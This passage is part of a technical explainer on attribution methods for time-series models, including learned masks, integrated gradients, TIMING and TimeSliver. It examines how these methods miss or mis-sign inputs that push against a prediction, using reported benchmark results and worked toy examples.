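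The comparison with TIMING isn't like for like either. The agent trained two kinds of classifier and combined their results. This matters because CPD depends on how strongly a classifier reacts as well as on the explanation. The agent also checked its CPD 13 times during the run and used the results to decide what to change next. The last intermediate result Garikaparthi and colleagues list was 0.126 with averages, about an hour before the final 0.589. The agent's mean CPD over all three runs was only 0.329 with averages and 0.337 with zeros, well below TIMING's.

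A high CPD shows that replacing the top-ranked inputs changed the output a lot, for a particular model and replacement value. It doesn't prove that the explanation found the opposing inputs or gave any input the correct sign. In the four-input model, a ranking that starts with A and B has a CPD of 6, and one that starts with D and C has a CPD of 4, although only the second includes D. Reversing all four signs, so that A gets −4 and D gets +3, doesn't change the absolute values, so CPD stays at 7.

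Checking direction requires a test in which the sign matters. *TimeSliver* (2026) uses one for time-series classifiers. It masks the 2% or 5% of time points with the strongest negative scores and measures whether the predicted class's score rises. If the signs are right, these points should all push the score down, so removing them together should raise it without any cancellation. In the four-input model, the test would remove D, and the score would rise from 4 to 7. The test can't assess a learned mask, which has no negative scores.

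## What do experiments on trained models show?

Most of the experimental evidence about masks and opposing inputs comes from work that Jang and colleagues presented at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. They compared TIMING, their variant of IG, with 13 other explanation methods on two synthetic datasets and six real ones. The real datasets cover hospital mortality, physical activity, boiler faults, epileptic seizures, semiconductor production and household freezers. The main classifier was a recurrent network with one layer of 200 units. Each result is an average over five cross-validation runs, which train and test the model on different splits of the data.

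### Two tests that disagree

On the hospital data, Jang and colleagues replaced readings with zeros and got these results for IG and the five mask methods:

| Method | CPD after 50 removals (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness × 100 (higher is better) | Sufficiency × 100 (lower is better) | Predictions retained (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.342 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 97.4% |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 23.37 | −8.43 | 93.2% |
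| TimeX | 0.064 | −1.70 | 3.81 | 97.4% |
| Dynamask | 0.052 | 1.63 | 0.08 | 97.4% |
| TimeX++ | 0.027 | −0.94 | 1.89 | 98.7% |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 12.69 | −7.11 | 92.1% |

The last three columns cover the top 20% of readings, about 307 of the 1,536. Removing Extrmask's top 20% together lowered the predicted class's probability by 23 percentage points on average, compared with about 0.1 points for IG's top 20%. ContraLSP also did far better than IG on this test.

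IG ranks first on CPD and ContraLSP ranks last. With two classes, CPD includes every change twice, so half the CPD score is the total movement in the probability of death. Removing IG's top 50 readings one at a time moved that probability by a total of 17 percentage points, counting rises and falls alike. For ContraLSP's top 50, the total was less than one percentage point.

Sign cancellation explains how IG can score so well on CPD and so badly on comprehensiveness, but it doesn't explain why the masks have a low CPD.

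### How much of the gap could come from opposing inputs?

IG's signed ranking, which puts the opposing inputs last, had a CPD of 0.248, which is 0.094 lower than that of its absolute ranking. A mask that ranked the supporting inputs well and missed only the opposing ones would give an order similar to the signed ranking.

Extrmask's 0.204 is not far below 0.248, so missing the opposing inputs could account for about two-thirds of the gap between Extrmask and IG. But ContraLSP and TimeX++ are more than 0.3 below IG, and missing those inputs would explain less than a third of that gap. Unless IG's signs are badly wrong, these two methods probably rank the supporting inputs poorly as well.

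Methods that don't learn a mask can also have a very low CPD on this task. Feature occlusion replaces one reading at a time with zero or random noise and records the change in the output. It has no sparsity penalty and no mechanism for ignoring opposing inputs, yet its CPD was 0.016, almost as low as ContraLSP's.

ContraLSP's results are also strange when compared with each other. Removing its top 307 readings together lowered the predicted class's probability by 12.69 points. Removing them one at a time must change the prediction by at least as much in total, so if both tests used the same ranking, its CPD after 307 removals must be at least 0.254. After 100 removals, its CPD was only 0.028. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from readings ranked 101st to 307th, which shouldn't happen if ContraLSP ranked the most important readings first.

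The gap between IG and the masks appeared on every real dataset. These are the CPD values after removing the top 10% of inputs and replacing them with zeros:

| Dataset | IG | Extrmask | ContraLSP | TimeX++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital mortality | 0.549 | 0.305 | 0.051 | 0.074 |
| Physical activity | 0.573 | 0.380 | 0.059 | 0.070 |
| Boiler faults | 0.752 | 0.400 | 0.496 | 0.208 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.054 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
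| Semiconductor production | 0.500 | 0.202 | 0.121 | 0.000 |
| Household freezers | 0.405 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 0.216 |

The physical activity data has eight classes, and training a mask to match eight probabilities should favor keeping opposing inputs more than training it to match two. If zeros on opposing inputs were the main cause of the gap, it might be smaller there. Relative to IG, Extrmask does a little better than it does on the hospital data, but ContraLSP and TimeX++ do about the same. This is weak evidence, since the datasets differ in many other ways and a mask trained only on the predicted label wouldn't benefit from the extra classes.

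TimeX++ scored 0.000 on the semiconductor data, where the top 10% is about 15 time points. Removing those points barely changed the output. A mask that found the strongest supporting inputs and missed only the opposing ones would normally do much better.

Changing the classifier made little difference to how the methods ranked. Jang and colleagues repeated the hospital experiment with a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and a Transformer, which uses attention to combine information across time. IG's CPD after 50 removals was 0.925 on the convolutional network and 0.103 on the Transformer. Extrmask reached about half of IG's value on each, while ContraLSP reached about a seventh on the convolutional network and a ninth on the Transformer. On the convolutional network, removing ContraLSP's top 20% together also changed 42% of the predictions, compared with about 10% for IG.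 The results of the two tests therefore conflicted even more sharply on this network than on the recurrent one.

### The claim about zeros

Jang and colleagues infer from the CPD and CPP results that methods such as Extrmask and ContraLSP "tend to assign zero importance to negatively important features". A direct test would measure each reading's contribution by replacing it alone, then check the mask values of the readings that push strongly against the prediction. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports such a test.

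CPP comes closer to a direct test than CPD. If every reading that a mask scored zero had no effect, removing those readings would leave the output unchanged. Jang and colleagues present their CPP results only as curves, and observe that readings the masks ranked as unimportant could change the predictions significantly. This supports the general claim that masks give low scores to readings that matter.

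A high CPP doesn't support the word "negatively", because CPP doesn't account for the direction of each change. In the four-input model, the mask (1, 0, 0, 0) leaves out B, C and D. Removing them one at a time gives a CPP of 6, half of which comes from the supporting inputs B and C. The high CPP on the hospital data could likewise come from supporting readings, opposing readings or a mixture.

The appendix illustrates the problem with a patient who died, and whose probability of death the model had put at 62.5%. IG and the other signed methods highlighted lactate in particular hours, while the unsigned methods didn't clearly pick it out. Jang and colleagues treat this as a failure of the unsigned methods, because high lactate is strongly linked to mortality. But high lactate would support a prediction of death, so the masks seem to have missed a supporting input.

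#### Ties

Ties among mask values could also distort both measures. If ContraLSP gave several hundred readings the maximum value, the first 50 removed could be almost any of them. Software that broke ties by position might remove the earliest hours first, which a recurrent network may rely on least. This would explain why ContraLSP's top 307 readings had a large effect and its top 100 had almost none, but Jang and colleagues don't report how many values were tied.

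*Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), an older benchmark, found signs of the same problem. One test started from an input of all zeros and restored the real values in order of importance until the model's predictions agreed with the original ones for 90% of the samples. On a dataset of handwritten characters, this took 12% of the values with IG's ranking and 55% with Dynamask's. Mercier and colleagues attribute Dynamask's generally weak results to its scores, which only divide inputs into significant and insignificant ones. Dynamask did better than IG on a dataset of machine faults, however, where it needed 50% of the values and IG needed 70%.

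#### Poor optimisation

The proof that the best mask excludes opposing inputs applies to the minimum of the objective. A real run may not reach that minimum, or the objective's weights may be badly chosen. Extrmask seems to have had one of these problems on State, the second synthetic dataset, where its area under recall (AUR) was 0.012, compared with 0.745 on the other, Switch-Feature. The State mask was close to zero on almost all of the inputs that the answer key marks as important, so it would miss opposing inputs along with supporting ones.

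#### Mismatched replacement values

IG measured each reading against zero, and the main tests also replaced readings with zero. Extrmask learns its replacement values with a network. If a reading matters little compared with its learned replacement but a lot compared with zero, its low mask value would be correct for Extrmask's comparison but look wrong in the tests that use zero.

The size of IG's lead depends on whether removed readings are replaced with zeros or averages, but IG stayed ahead on all six real datasets with both. On the hospital data, with the top 10% of readings removed, IG's CPD was about 11 times ContraLSP's with zeros and 5 times with averages. The choice mattered less against Extrmask, where IG's CPD was 1.8 times as high with zeros and 1.6 times with averages.

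### What happens when only the selected readings remain

The negative sufficiency scores are better evidence about opposing inputs, because the sign of a sufficiency score shows whether the probability rose or fell. Jang and colleagues state that lower values are better because they indicate less loss of information, so a positive value must mean that the probability fell. Extrmask's score of −8.43 therefore means that keeping only its top 20% of readings, and setting the rest to zero, raised the predicted class's probability by 8.43 points. For ContraLSP the rise was 7.11 points.

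So the other 80% of readings, taken together, had been lowering the prediction. This would be expected if Extrmask and ContraLSP had left strong opposing readings out of their selections. In the four-input model, keeping A and B and dropping C and D likewise raises the score, from 4 to 6.

The rise in probability must depend on which readings Extrmask and ContraLSP selected, because blanking 80% of a patient's record doesn't raise it by itself. The other methods' selections were the same size, and they all lowered the probability. Keeping only the top 20% from feature occlusion, TimeX or TimeX++ lowered it by between 1.6 and 3.8 points, and keeping IG's top 20% lowered it by 0.4.

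This evidence still covers a large group of readings, so either a few strong opposing readings or many weak ones could have caused the rise. It also doesn't show that the opposing readings had mask values of zero, because a reading outside the top 20% could have a value of 0.3.

The size of the rise is also hard to reconcile with part of the explanation. A mask that reproduced the original probability exactly would have a sufficiency of zero. A rise of 7 or 8 points seems more likely to come from an objective that rewards a higher probability for the predicted class. The test itself could also have caused the rise, because it replaces the unselected readings with zeros even if the method used other values during fitting, and it fixes the selection at 20% regardless of how much the mask kept.

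TimeX and TimeX++ show the opposite pattern. Removing the 20% of features they ranked highest slightly raised the predicted class's probability, and keeping only those features lowered it. If anything, the features they selected pushed against the prediction. The claim that masks give zero importance to negatively important features therefore fits Extrmask and ContraLSP much better than these two methods.

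The same figures show that the network isn't additive in its probabilities. If it were, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would add up to the same total for every method, namely the probability on the full input minus the probability on an all-zero input. The totals range from about −2 points for LIME, a signed method that fits a simple model around each example, to 15 for Extrmask. The sigmoid's curve might be the only reason, in which case the underlying score could still be additive. If readings also interact, the proof about the best mask doesn't strictly cover this network.

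### Matching the answer key

On Switch-Feature, where researchers know which inputs generated each label, Extrmask and ContraLSP came out ahead of IG on the answer key but behind it on CPD. Dynamask had a low precision as well as a low CPD:

| Method | CPD | Area under precision (AUP) | Area under recall (AUR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.196 | 0.918 | 0.433 |
| Extrmask | 0.174 | 0.978 | 0.745 |
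| ContraLSP | 0.158 | 0.970 | 0.851 |
| Dynamask | 0.069 | 0.362 | 0.754 |

Jang and colleagues interpret this as Extrmask and ContraLSP recovering the process that generated the data at the expense of explaining the model. They may be right, since a trained model doesn't have to rely on the inputs in the key.

The AUR figures also limit how many of the marked inputs can have a mask value of zero. An input with a mask value of 0.6 counts as found at every threshold up to 0.6, which is 60% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. Averaging recall over all thresholds therefore gives the average mask value of the marked inputs. ContraLSP's average was 0.851, so at most 15% of the marked inputs could have been zero in its masks. For Extrmask, the limit is about 26%.

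This result is the closest these experiments come to counting zeros, and it doesn't favour the claim. If more than 15% of the marked inputs opposed the model's predictions, ContraLSP must have given some of those opposing inputs a value above zero. If fewer did, it could have given all of them zero without visibly affecting AUR. Jang and colleagues don't report that share, so we can't tell from this result which happened.

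The same calculation makes IG's low AUR less worrying. Once researchers rescale IG's absolute scores to run from 0 to 1, an input with a third of the largest effect gets about 0.33, even if it is ranked correctly. A mask can give a 1 to both that input and the one with the largest effect. Masks therefore get a higher AUR for scores near the maximum, whether or not those scores reflect effect sizes.

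### A different hospital task

Kim and colleagues presented *Delta-XAI* at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Jang, Kim and Yang all co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check. It also addresses a different question, because it explains the change from one prediction to the next. Every hour, the model uses the last 48 hours of a patient's records to predict death within the next 24 hours.

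Kim and colleagues explain the change in probability for the class with the largest increase. Supporting inputs are those that contributed to the increase, and opposing inputs are those that limited it. For example, if a patient's risk rose despite better oxygen levels, the oxygen reading would be an opposing input. The argument about the best mask can therefore still apply, with the change in probability as the target.

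The classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory. Kim and colleagues removed 50 readings one by one from the top or bottom of each ranking, replaced each with the last earlier measurement and averaged over five runs. The November 2025 preprint gives these results, with CPD and CPP in thousandths:

| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) | Correlation with changes in output (higher is better) |
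|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 |
| Extrmask | 16.66 | 29.91 | 0.08 |
| TimeX | 16.99 | 50.34 | 0.03 |
| ContraLSP | 12.88 | 41.62 | 0.03 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | 0.04 |
| TimeX++ | 11.12 | 34.21 | 0.03 |

Extrmask beats IG on both CPD and CPP. TimeX beats IG on CPD but does much worse on CPP, and the other three masks do worse than IG on both. ContraLSP's CPD is 96% of IG's, compared with 4% in the earlier hospital experiment. For feature occlusion, the figures are 98% and 5%. Since feature occlusion isn't a mask, much of the earlier gap probably came from the task, the model or the replacement value rather than anything particular to masks.

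Extrmask's lead on CPP also depends on the number of removals. When Kim and colleagues averaged CPP over every cut-off up to 50, IG did better, scoring 13.97 to Extrmask's 15.13. For at least some smaller cut-offs, removing Extrmask's lowest-ranked readings must have disturbed the output more than removing IG's did. Any exact zeros would be among those readings, but again CPP doesn't show whether they supported or opposed the change.

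The last column of the table shows the correlation between the scores and the change in output as each reading is removed. All the masks do worse than IG. Zeros on opposing readings would lower this correlation, but so would any mask with values close to 0 or 1, because such a mask gives nearly the same score to readings with quite different effects.

#### Why IG lost its lead

IG's own results on this task are odd, because removing the 50 readings it ranked lowest moved the output two and a half times as much as removing the 50 it ranked highest. Every other method in the comparison had the same problem except SWING, a new variant of IG from Kim and colleagues.

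A mismatch in replacement values could be responsible. IG normally measures a reading against zero, while this test replaces it with the previous measurement. A very high lactate that hasn't changed since the previous measurement would get a large IG score, but replacing it wouldn't change the prediction. SWING measures each set of readings against earlier ones, much as the test does, and it had the best CPD (23.87), CPP (17.76) and correlation (0.40) of all the methods. The earlier experiment may have favoured IG because both IG and the test used zeros.

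However, the replacement value can't be the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues used the same procedure on a model that predicts sepsis within 12 hours, using intensive-care records from PhysioNet 2019. IG beat all five masks on both measures, with a CPD of 2.68 and a CPP of 3.19. TimeX++, the best mask on both, had 1.76 and 3.99.

A rise in a mask value from 0.2 to 0.8 doesn't mean that the reading contributed 0.6 more to the prediction. In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues used Dynamask to explain two predictions separately, then subtracted the mask values to explain the change between them. The CPD was only 0.14, compared with 11.72 when they fitted the mask directly to the change, and the correlation with the changes in output became negative, at −0.19. Subtraction works exactly for IG with a fixed baseline, because its scores are in the same unit as the output.

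### Removing the most opposing time points

Of these three papers, only *TimeSliver* tests opposing inputs directly. It introduces a classifier that gives each time point separate positive and negative scores. The test removes the time points with the strongest negative scores and checks whether this raises the predicted class's score, measured before conversion to a probability.

The test covers sleep stages from electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings of brain activity, recordings of animal sounds, and FordA, a dataset of machine faults. These are the changes after removing 2% of the time points, with the spread of the results:

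| Method | EEG | Animal sounds | FordA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 0.26 ± 0.22 | −0.07 ± 0.22 | 0.02 ± 0.07 |
| IG | 0.16 ± 0.17 | −0.12 ± 0.27 | 0.02 ± 0.08 |
| TimeX++ | 0.12 ± 0.16 | −0.09 ± 0.23 | −0.01 ± 0.17 |
| Random choice | −0.11 ± 0.20 | −0.25 ± 0.27 | −0.04 ± 0.17 |

On the EEG data, removing 60 of the 3,000 time points raised the score for all three methods, while removing random points lowered it. Removing 5% gave similar results. This suggests that the recordings contain opposing inputs and that signed scores can find some of them. The spreads are about as large as the rises, so the ranking of the three methods is uncertain.

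The other two datasets showed little or no rise. *TimeSliver* attributes this to a lack of opposing time points in most samples. The methods may also have failed to find them, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. If opposing inputs are rare in such data, a mask that ignores them leaves out little.

The design also ties the scores less closely to any single model. The researchers computed IG and TimeX++ scores from a convolutional network, then measured how the removals affected four different networks and averaged the results. An input that opposes a prediction in one network may support it in another, so the average depends partly on how similar the networks are.

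A second EEG result supports the same conclusion. The researchers retrained the networks on only the highest-ranked time points, gradually increasing the share they kept. Accuracy fell sharply when they added back the lowest-ranked points, which *TimeSliver* interprets as a sign of opposing segments. But retraining produces a new network, so this is weaker evidence about what the original one did. The selected time points also depend on the class being explained, so their positions alone may give the new network a clue to the answer.

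The TimeX++ result could be the most relevant to masks, but *TimeSliver* doesn't explain how the most negative time points were chosen for TimeX++, which gives no negative scores. The researchers may have used its lowest scores. If so, the points that TimeX++ scored as least important were, on average, pushing against the EEG predictions, since removing them raised the class's score by 0.12, while removing random points lowered it by 0.11. That would be more direct evidence that masks can give zero importance to opposing inputs than any of the CPD or CPP results. If the researchers chose the points in some other way, the result has no bearing on the zeros.

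## How can opposing inputs be found, and how far can their signs be trusted?

The simplest way to find an opposing input is to replace each input alone and measure how the prediction changes. For the four-input model, this takes five runs, one on the full input and one with each input replaced. D's opposing effect is visible because no supporting input changes at the same time to offset it.

This works best on the score before the model converts it into a probability. The full input has a score of 4, which converts to 98.2%, so the probability can fall much further than it can rise. Replacing D raises it by only 1.7 points, so D looks like the least important of the four inputs even though it has the second-largest effect on the score.

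Integrated gradients (IG) doesn't have this problem here. At every point on its path the sigmoid scales all four slopes by the same factor, so the proportions survive:

| Input | Contribution to the score | Contribution to the probability, replaced alone | IG on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +48.2 points | +48.2 points |
| B | +2 | +10.1 points | +24.1 points |
| C | +1 | +2.9 points | +12.1 points |
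| D | −3 | −1.7 points | −36.2 points |

IG also takes less compute for large inputs. Replacing each reading of one hospital patient takes 1,537 runs, while IG needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations however many readings there are.

### TIMING

Jang and colleagues see two weaknesses in IG for time series. With zero as the replacement value, every series on the path is a scaled-down copy of the real one. Its readings keep their proportions to each other, so IG doesn't measure how the model responds when a pattern over time breaks. The scaled-down series may also be unlike anything in the training data, which makes the model's slopes there less trustworthy.

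TIMING leaves random segments of the series at their real values and moves only the rest. Let $M$ be a table with a 1 for every cell that moves and a 0 for every cell that stays intact. Unlike a learned mask, $M$ comes from a random draw. The score for cell $i$ is

$$\mathrm{TIMING}_i = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[\, x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c\big(\alpha M \cdot x + (1-M)\cdot x\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_i = 1 \right].$$

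The bracketed expression is ordinary IG with a partly intact starting point. The average includes only draws in which cell $i$ moves, because a cell's effect can't be measured while it stays intact. Each segment is a run of consecutive time steps in one variable. The default for the hospital data is 50 segments of 10 to 48 hours, which by a rough calculation leaves a little over half of the table intact.

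TIMING draws new segments at each point along a single path, because a full IG calculation for every draw would be slow. This way, it takes about as long as IG, at 0.04 seconds per patient.

Averaging each cell over a different set of draws loses completeness, meaning the scores no longer have to add up to the total change in output. Each draw has its own starting point and therefore its own total, and the averaging mixes those totals. The scores still equal the contributions in an additive model, but in other models a TIMING score of −3 is no longer a share of any particular total.

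The benefit was modest on the hospital data, where CPD rose from 0.342 to 0.366. Leaving random single readings intact instead of segments produced up to half of that gain. CPD can't show whether TIMING's signs are more reliable than IG's.

### TimeSliver

TimeSliver is a classifier with signed scores built into its design. It cuts the series into short overlapping segments and describes each one in two ways. A table $Z$ records how often each variable falls into each range of values during the segment, and a small convolutional network produces a list of learned features $Q$. The model multiplies the two descriptions and adds up the results over all segments $k$:

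$$P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki} Q_{kj} .$$

A linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$ then turns $P$ into the class score. Each segment therefore adds a separate piece, $w_{ij} Z_{ki} Q_{kj}$, for every pair of $i$ and $j$. TimeSliver collects the positive pieces in one score and the negative pieces in another. With $s_{ij}$ as the sign of $w_{ij}$, the positive score is

$$\phi_k^{+} = \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}| \, \frac{\max(0,\; s_{ij} Z_{ki} Q_{kj})}{\max_l \max(0,\; s_{ij} Z_{li} Q_{lj})} ,$$

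and the negative score $\phi_k^{-}$ uses $-s_{ij}$ instead. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) One segment can have both scores, if some of its features favour the predicted class and others count against it.

The positive score gives zero to any segment that only opposes the prediction, as *TimeSliver* acknowledges in its appendix. A plot of that score alone leaves those segments blank, as a mask would.

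The denominator also makes the sizes of the two scores hard to compare. If A, B, C and D were segments that each added one piece to the same entry of $P$, with a weight of 1, their positive scores would be 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. D's negative score would be 1, because D is the strongest opposing segment. A and D would look equally strong, although they contribute +4 and −3.

TimeSliver also has two practical limits. It scores whole time steps, so for a hospital patient it could flag hour 40 but not the lactate reading at that hour. And it explains only its own predictions, so a hospital that already uses another network would have to switch to TimeSliver. Switching could lower accuracy, since on the EEG sleep data TimeSliver was 72% accurate, compared with 78% for a convolutional network.

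### A second mask for the rival class

Another option is to fit a second mask to the class that the model rejected. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach to text in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*. They wanted to extract a review's pros and cons separately, whereas earlier methods made a single selection that combined them.

For each class, Chang and colleagues train two selector networks, which choose words, and a classifier. To find praise, one selector chooses words from positive reviews and the other from negative reviews, while the classifier learns to tell which kind of review a selection came from. Training rewards the selector for negative reviews when the classifier mistakes its selections for ones from positive reviews, so it learns to pick out whatever praise the negative reviews contain. The researchers prove that, in a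 simplified setting where words occur independently, both selectors do best by choosing words that are more common in positive reviews.

However, all these networks learn from labelled reviews. Their selections show which words indicate praise in the data, but an existing classifier may rely on different words.

Fitting a second mask to an existing model is an untested proposal. MaRC, the text method of Brinner and Zarrieß, would be a natural starting point because its objective accepts any class, including one that the model didn't predict. In a two-class version of the four-input model, the rival's score is the predicted class's score with the sign reversed, so A, B, C and D contribute −4, −2, −1 and +3 to the rival's score. A preservation objective that rewards a high rival score keeps every input that contributes more than the penalty weight $\lambda$. For any $\lambda$ below 3, the second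 mask is therefore (0, 0, 0, 1), which gives a 1 to D, an input that had a 0 in the first mask.

This works only if the objective rewards a high score. If it rewards matching the original output instead, the second mask is again (1, 0, 0, 0), because with two classes, a mask that reproduces the rival class's probability also reproduces the predicted class's.

With eight classes, there are seven rivals and potentially seven extra masks. Each extra mask takes as much computation as the first. MaRC needs hundreds of forward passes and gradient calculations, which take two to three minutes for one text with a standard language model. A single mask that keeps few inputs while pushing the predicted class's score as low as possible could replace all seven, though it wouldn't show which rival an input favoured. The pair of masks also gives A and D the same value of 1, so it recovers the direction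 of D's effect but not its size.

### Ranking signed scores

Signed scores don't help if the next step throws away the negative ones. Suppose the four-input model has a fifth input, E, which it ignores completely. There are three common ways to rank the scores:

| Ranked by | Order | Position of D |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | A, D, B, C, E | Second |
| Positive part | A, B, C, then D and E tied | Level with an input that does nothing |
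| Signed value | A, B, C, E, D | Below an input that does nothing |

Taking the positive part sets every negative score to zero, which recreates the original problem. IG correctly finds that D contributes −3, but D then gets the same 0 in the ranking that a mask would give it. Jang and colleagues compare this step to Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, two widely used methods for images that also discard negative values. The signed ranking keeps D apart from E, but readers need to know that the bottom of the list holds strong opposing inputs. Otherwise, they will mistake D for an unimportant input.

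In a *TimeSliver* experiment, explanation quality fell by 13% when the researchers replaced the step that separates positive from negative pieces with absolute values, so that a segment's supporting and opposing pieces counted alike. They generally measure this quality on synthetic data by checking how well the positive scores match an answer key.

But the key marks the patterns that define the class, so a score that also highlights opposing segments will match it less well, even if those segments strongly affect the model. The 13% is good evidence that separating the signs helps find support for a class. It doesn't show that absolute values are a poor way to find everything that affects the output, and it doesn't test the negative scores.

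The same paper also shows that opposite signs can cancel out within an explanation. When TimeSliver adds each segment's positive and negative pieces together, agreement with the key falls from at least 0.94 to 0.75 on one of the four synthetic datasets and to 0.70 on another. On the other two, it changes little or not at all.

For finding inputs like D, the best choice is to rank by absolute value and show the sign next to each score.

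### A sign depends on the other inputs

In an additive model an input has only one sign. Interactions can change that. Take a model with two inputs and the score

$$f(a, b) = 2a + 2b - 3ab ,$$

where both inputs equal 1 and both replacement values are 0. Either input alone gives a score of 2, and the two together give 1. The last term might represent a model that treats two alarming readings as less worrying when they occur together, perhaps because the combination suggests a treatable condition.

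The sign of $b$'s contribution depends on how it is measured. Removing $b$ from the full input raises the score from 1 to 2, so $b$ counts as an opposing input with a contribution of −1. Adding $b$ to an empty input raises the score from 0 to 2, so there it supports the prediction. IG averages the slope $2 - 3a$ as $a$ goes from 0 to 1, which gives $b$ a score of +0.5.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, explain the difference by writing a model as a sum of separate terms and interaction terms. IG splits an interaction between two inputs according to their powers, so $a$ and $b$ each get half of the −3, and $b$ gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Replacing $b$ alone removes the whole −3 along with the 2, so $b$ gets 2 − 3 = −1. The same is true of $a$, so both inputs count as opposing. Their contributions sum to −2, although the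 score is 1 point higher with both inputs than with neither.

TIMING can give either sign. When $a$ stays intact, the slope for $b$ is −1 throughout, and when $a$ moves too, the average slope is +0.5. If $a$ stays intact in half of the draws, $b$ gets −0.25, and if it stays intact in a third, $b$ gets 0. The sign therefore depends on how much of the series the user chooses to leave intact, which has nothing to do with the model. Completeness is lost here too, because two scores of −0.25 sum to −0.5 instead of 1.

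IG can also give a misleading score of zero to an input that opposes the prediction, even without a sparsity penalty. If the interaction term is $-3a^2b$, the score with both inputs is still 1, and removing $a$ still raises it to 2. But IG now assigns two-thirds of the interaction to $a$, because $a$ is squared, so the IG score for $a$ is 2 − 2 = 0.

The proposed second mask would also fail in this model, because it would select inputs that lower the score when most of the others are missing, and neither $a$ nor $b$ does that.

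All of these scores are calculated correctly, but they measure different things. Only the −1 describes the effect of changing $b$ in the input the model actually received.

### A sign depends on the replacement value and the class

Each contribution is measured against a replacement value, so changing that value can reverse the contribution's sign, as in the earlier example of a blood pressure that lowered the predicted risk, but by less than a survivor's would. It can also reduce the score to zero. In normalised hospital data with zero as the replacement, an average blood pressure gets an IG score of 0 even if the model relies on it heavily. Deng and colleagues describe the same bias in images, where a black replacement skews the scores towards white pixels and away from black ones, including those that belong to the object.

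A good replacement can be hard to choose for heart recordings. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) use IG to explain a network that recognises physical exertion from an electrocardiogram (ECG). They use a resting ECG as the replacement rather than all zeros, because no living heart produces an all-zero signal and cardiologists also judge a recording by how it differs from a normal one.

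If the resting recording starts at a different point in the heartbeat, a quiet moment in one recording may line up with a peak in the other. The difference is then large and negative for reasons unrelated to exertion, and IG gives that moment a large score whose sign is meaningless. Getnet and colleagues try to prevent this by shifting the resting ECG by up to one heartbeat and keeping the position where it best matches the other recording. Their measure of a match ignores its sign, so in principle it could select a position where the two recordings are mirror images, which would worsen the problem.

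Deng and colleagues suggest averaging over several replacement values so that no single one dominates. This reduces the bias but can also cancel signs. If an input contributes −3 against one replacement and +3 against another, its average contribution is zero. For finding opposing inputs, it's safer to report the result for each replacement separately.

An input's sign depends just as much on which class is being explained. In a two-class task, every sign flips when the explanation switches from death to survival. Most methods explain whichever class the model predicted, so the same reassuring blood pressure opposes a prediction of death and supports a prediction of survival. Averaging those signed scores over a ward would give a result close to zero and hide a consistent effect. Explaining the risk of death for every patient avoids this.

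### When time steps move together

Neighbouring readings in a time series often carry almost the same information. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), a preprint from July, tests what this does to importance scores in three small forecasting models. Each model has two time steps, $x_1$ and $x_2$, as inputs:

- $f_1 = \beta x_2$ ignores $x_1$.
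- $f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$ uses both.
- $f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1)$ contains $x_1$, but in the data for this model $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$, so the part in brackets is always zero.

These are the average scores for $x_1$:

| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
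| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The preprint counts the signed methods' 0.20 for $f_3$ as an error, because $f_3$ and $f_1$ give identical forecasts on all the data that can occur. Dynamask, which learns a mask, and WinIT avoid this error but barely register $x_1$ in $f_2$, where it has a real effect.

Whether IG is wrong about $f_3$ depends on the question. Changing $x_1$ alone changes the output of $f_3$, and a contribution measures that change. But the question in the preprint is how the model behaves on realistic series, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ always change together.

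The preprint examines the size of average scores in forecasting and doesn't test signs, but its third model shows how a sign can mislead. With $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\delta = 1$, the model is $f_3 = 3x_2 - 2x_1$. If both inputs are 1, their contributions are +3 and −2, so $x_1$ looks like a strong opposing input. But the two inputs are equal in every real series, so the forecast rises when they rise. It is more useful to replace both together, which gives a contribution of +1.

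Carrying the last measurement forward creates exact copies of this kind in hospital data. The sign for a single copied hour may carry very little information, so it makes more sense to replace the whole stretch of copies.

### Checking an existing mask

A practitioner who already has a mask can test the inputs it assigns zero importance without fitting anything new. The procedure below replaces inputs both one at a time and as a group to show where effects of opposite sign cancel. It uses the model's score before conversion to a probability.

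1. List the inputs with a mask value near zero, for example below 0.05.
2. Replace each listed input alone, starting with the replacement value that the mask used, and record its contribution with the sign.
3. Replace all the listed inputs together and record the net change.
4. Compare the net change with the sum of the absolute contributions.
5. Replace all the inputs with negative contributions together, and see whether the score rises.
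6. Repeat the procedure with a second replacement value.
7. Repeat it with short segments of one variable in place of single readings.

For the mask (1, 0, 0, 0), the listed inputs are B, C and D, with contributions of +2, +1 and −3. The net change is 0, and the absolute contributions sum to 6. Replacing D in step 5 raises the score from 4 to 7, as expected from its negative contribution.

| Sum of absolute contributions | Net change | What it means |
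|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The listed inputs have little effect alone or all together, with this replacement value |
| Large | Small | Effects cancel, and any input with a large negative contribution is an opposing input that the mask missed |
| Large | Large | The mask left out inputs that matter and doesn't reproduce the output with these replacement values |
| Small | Large | The inputs can stand in for each other, so none matters alone but the group does |

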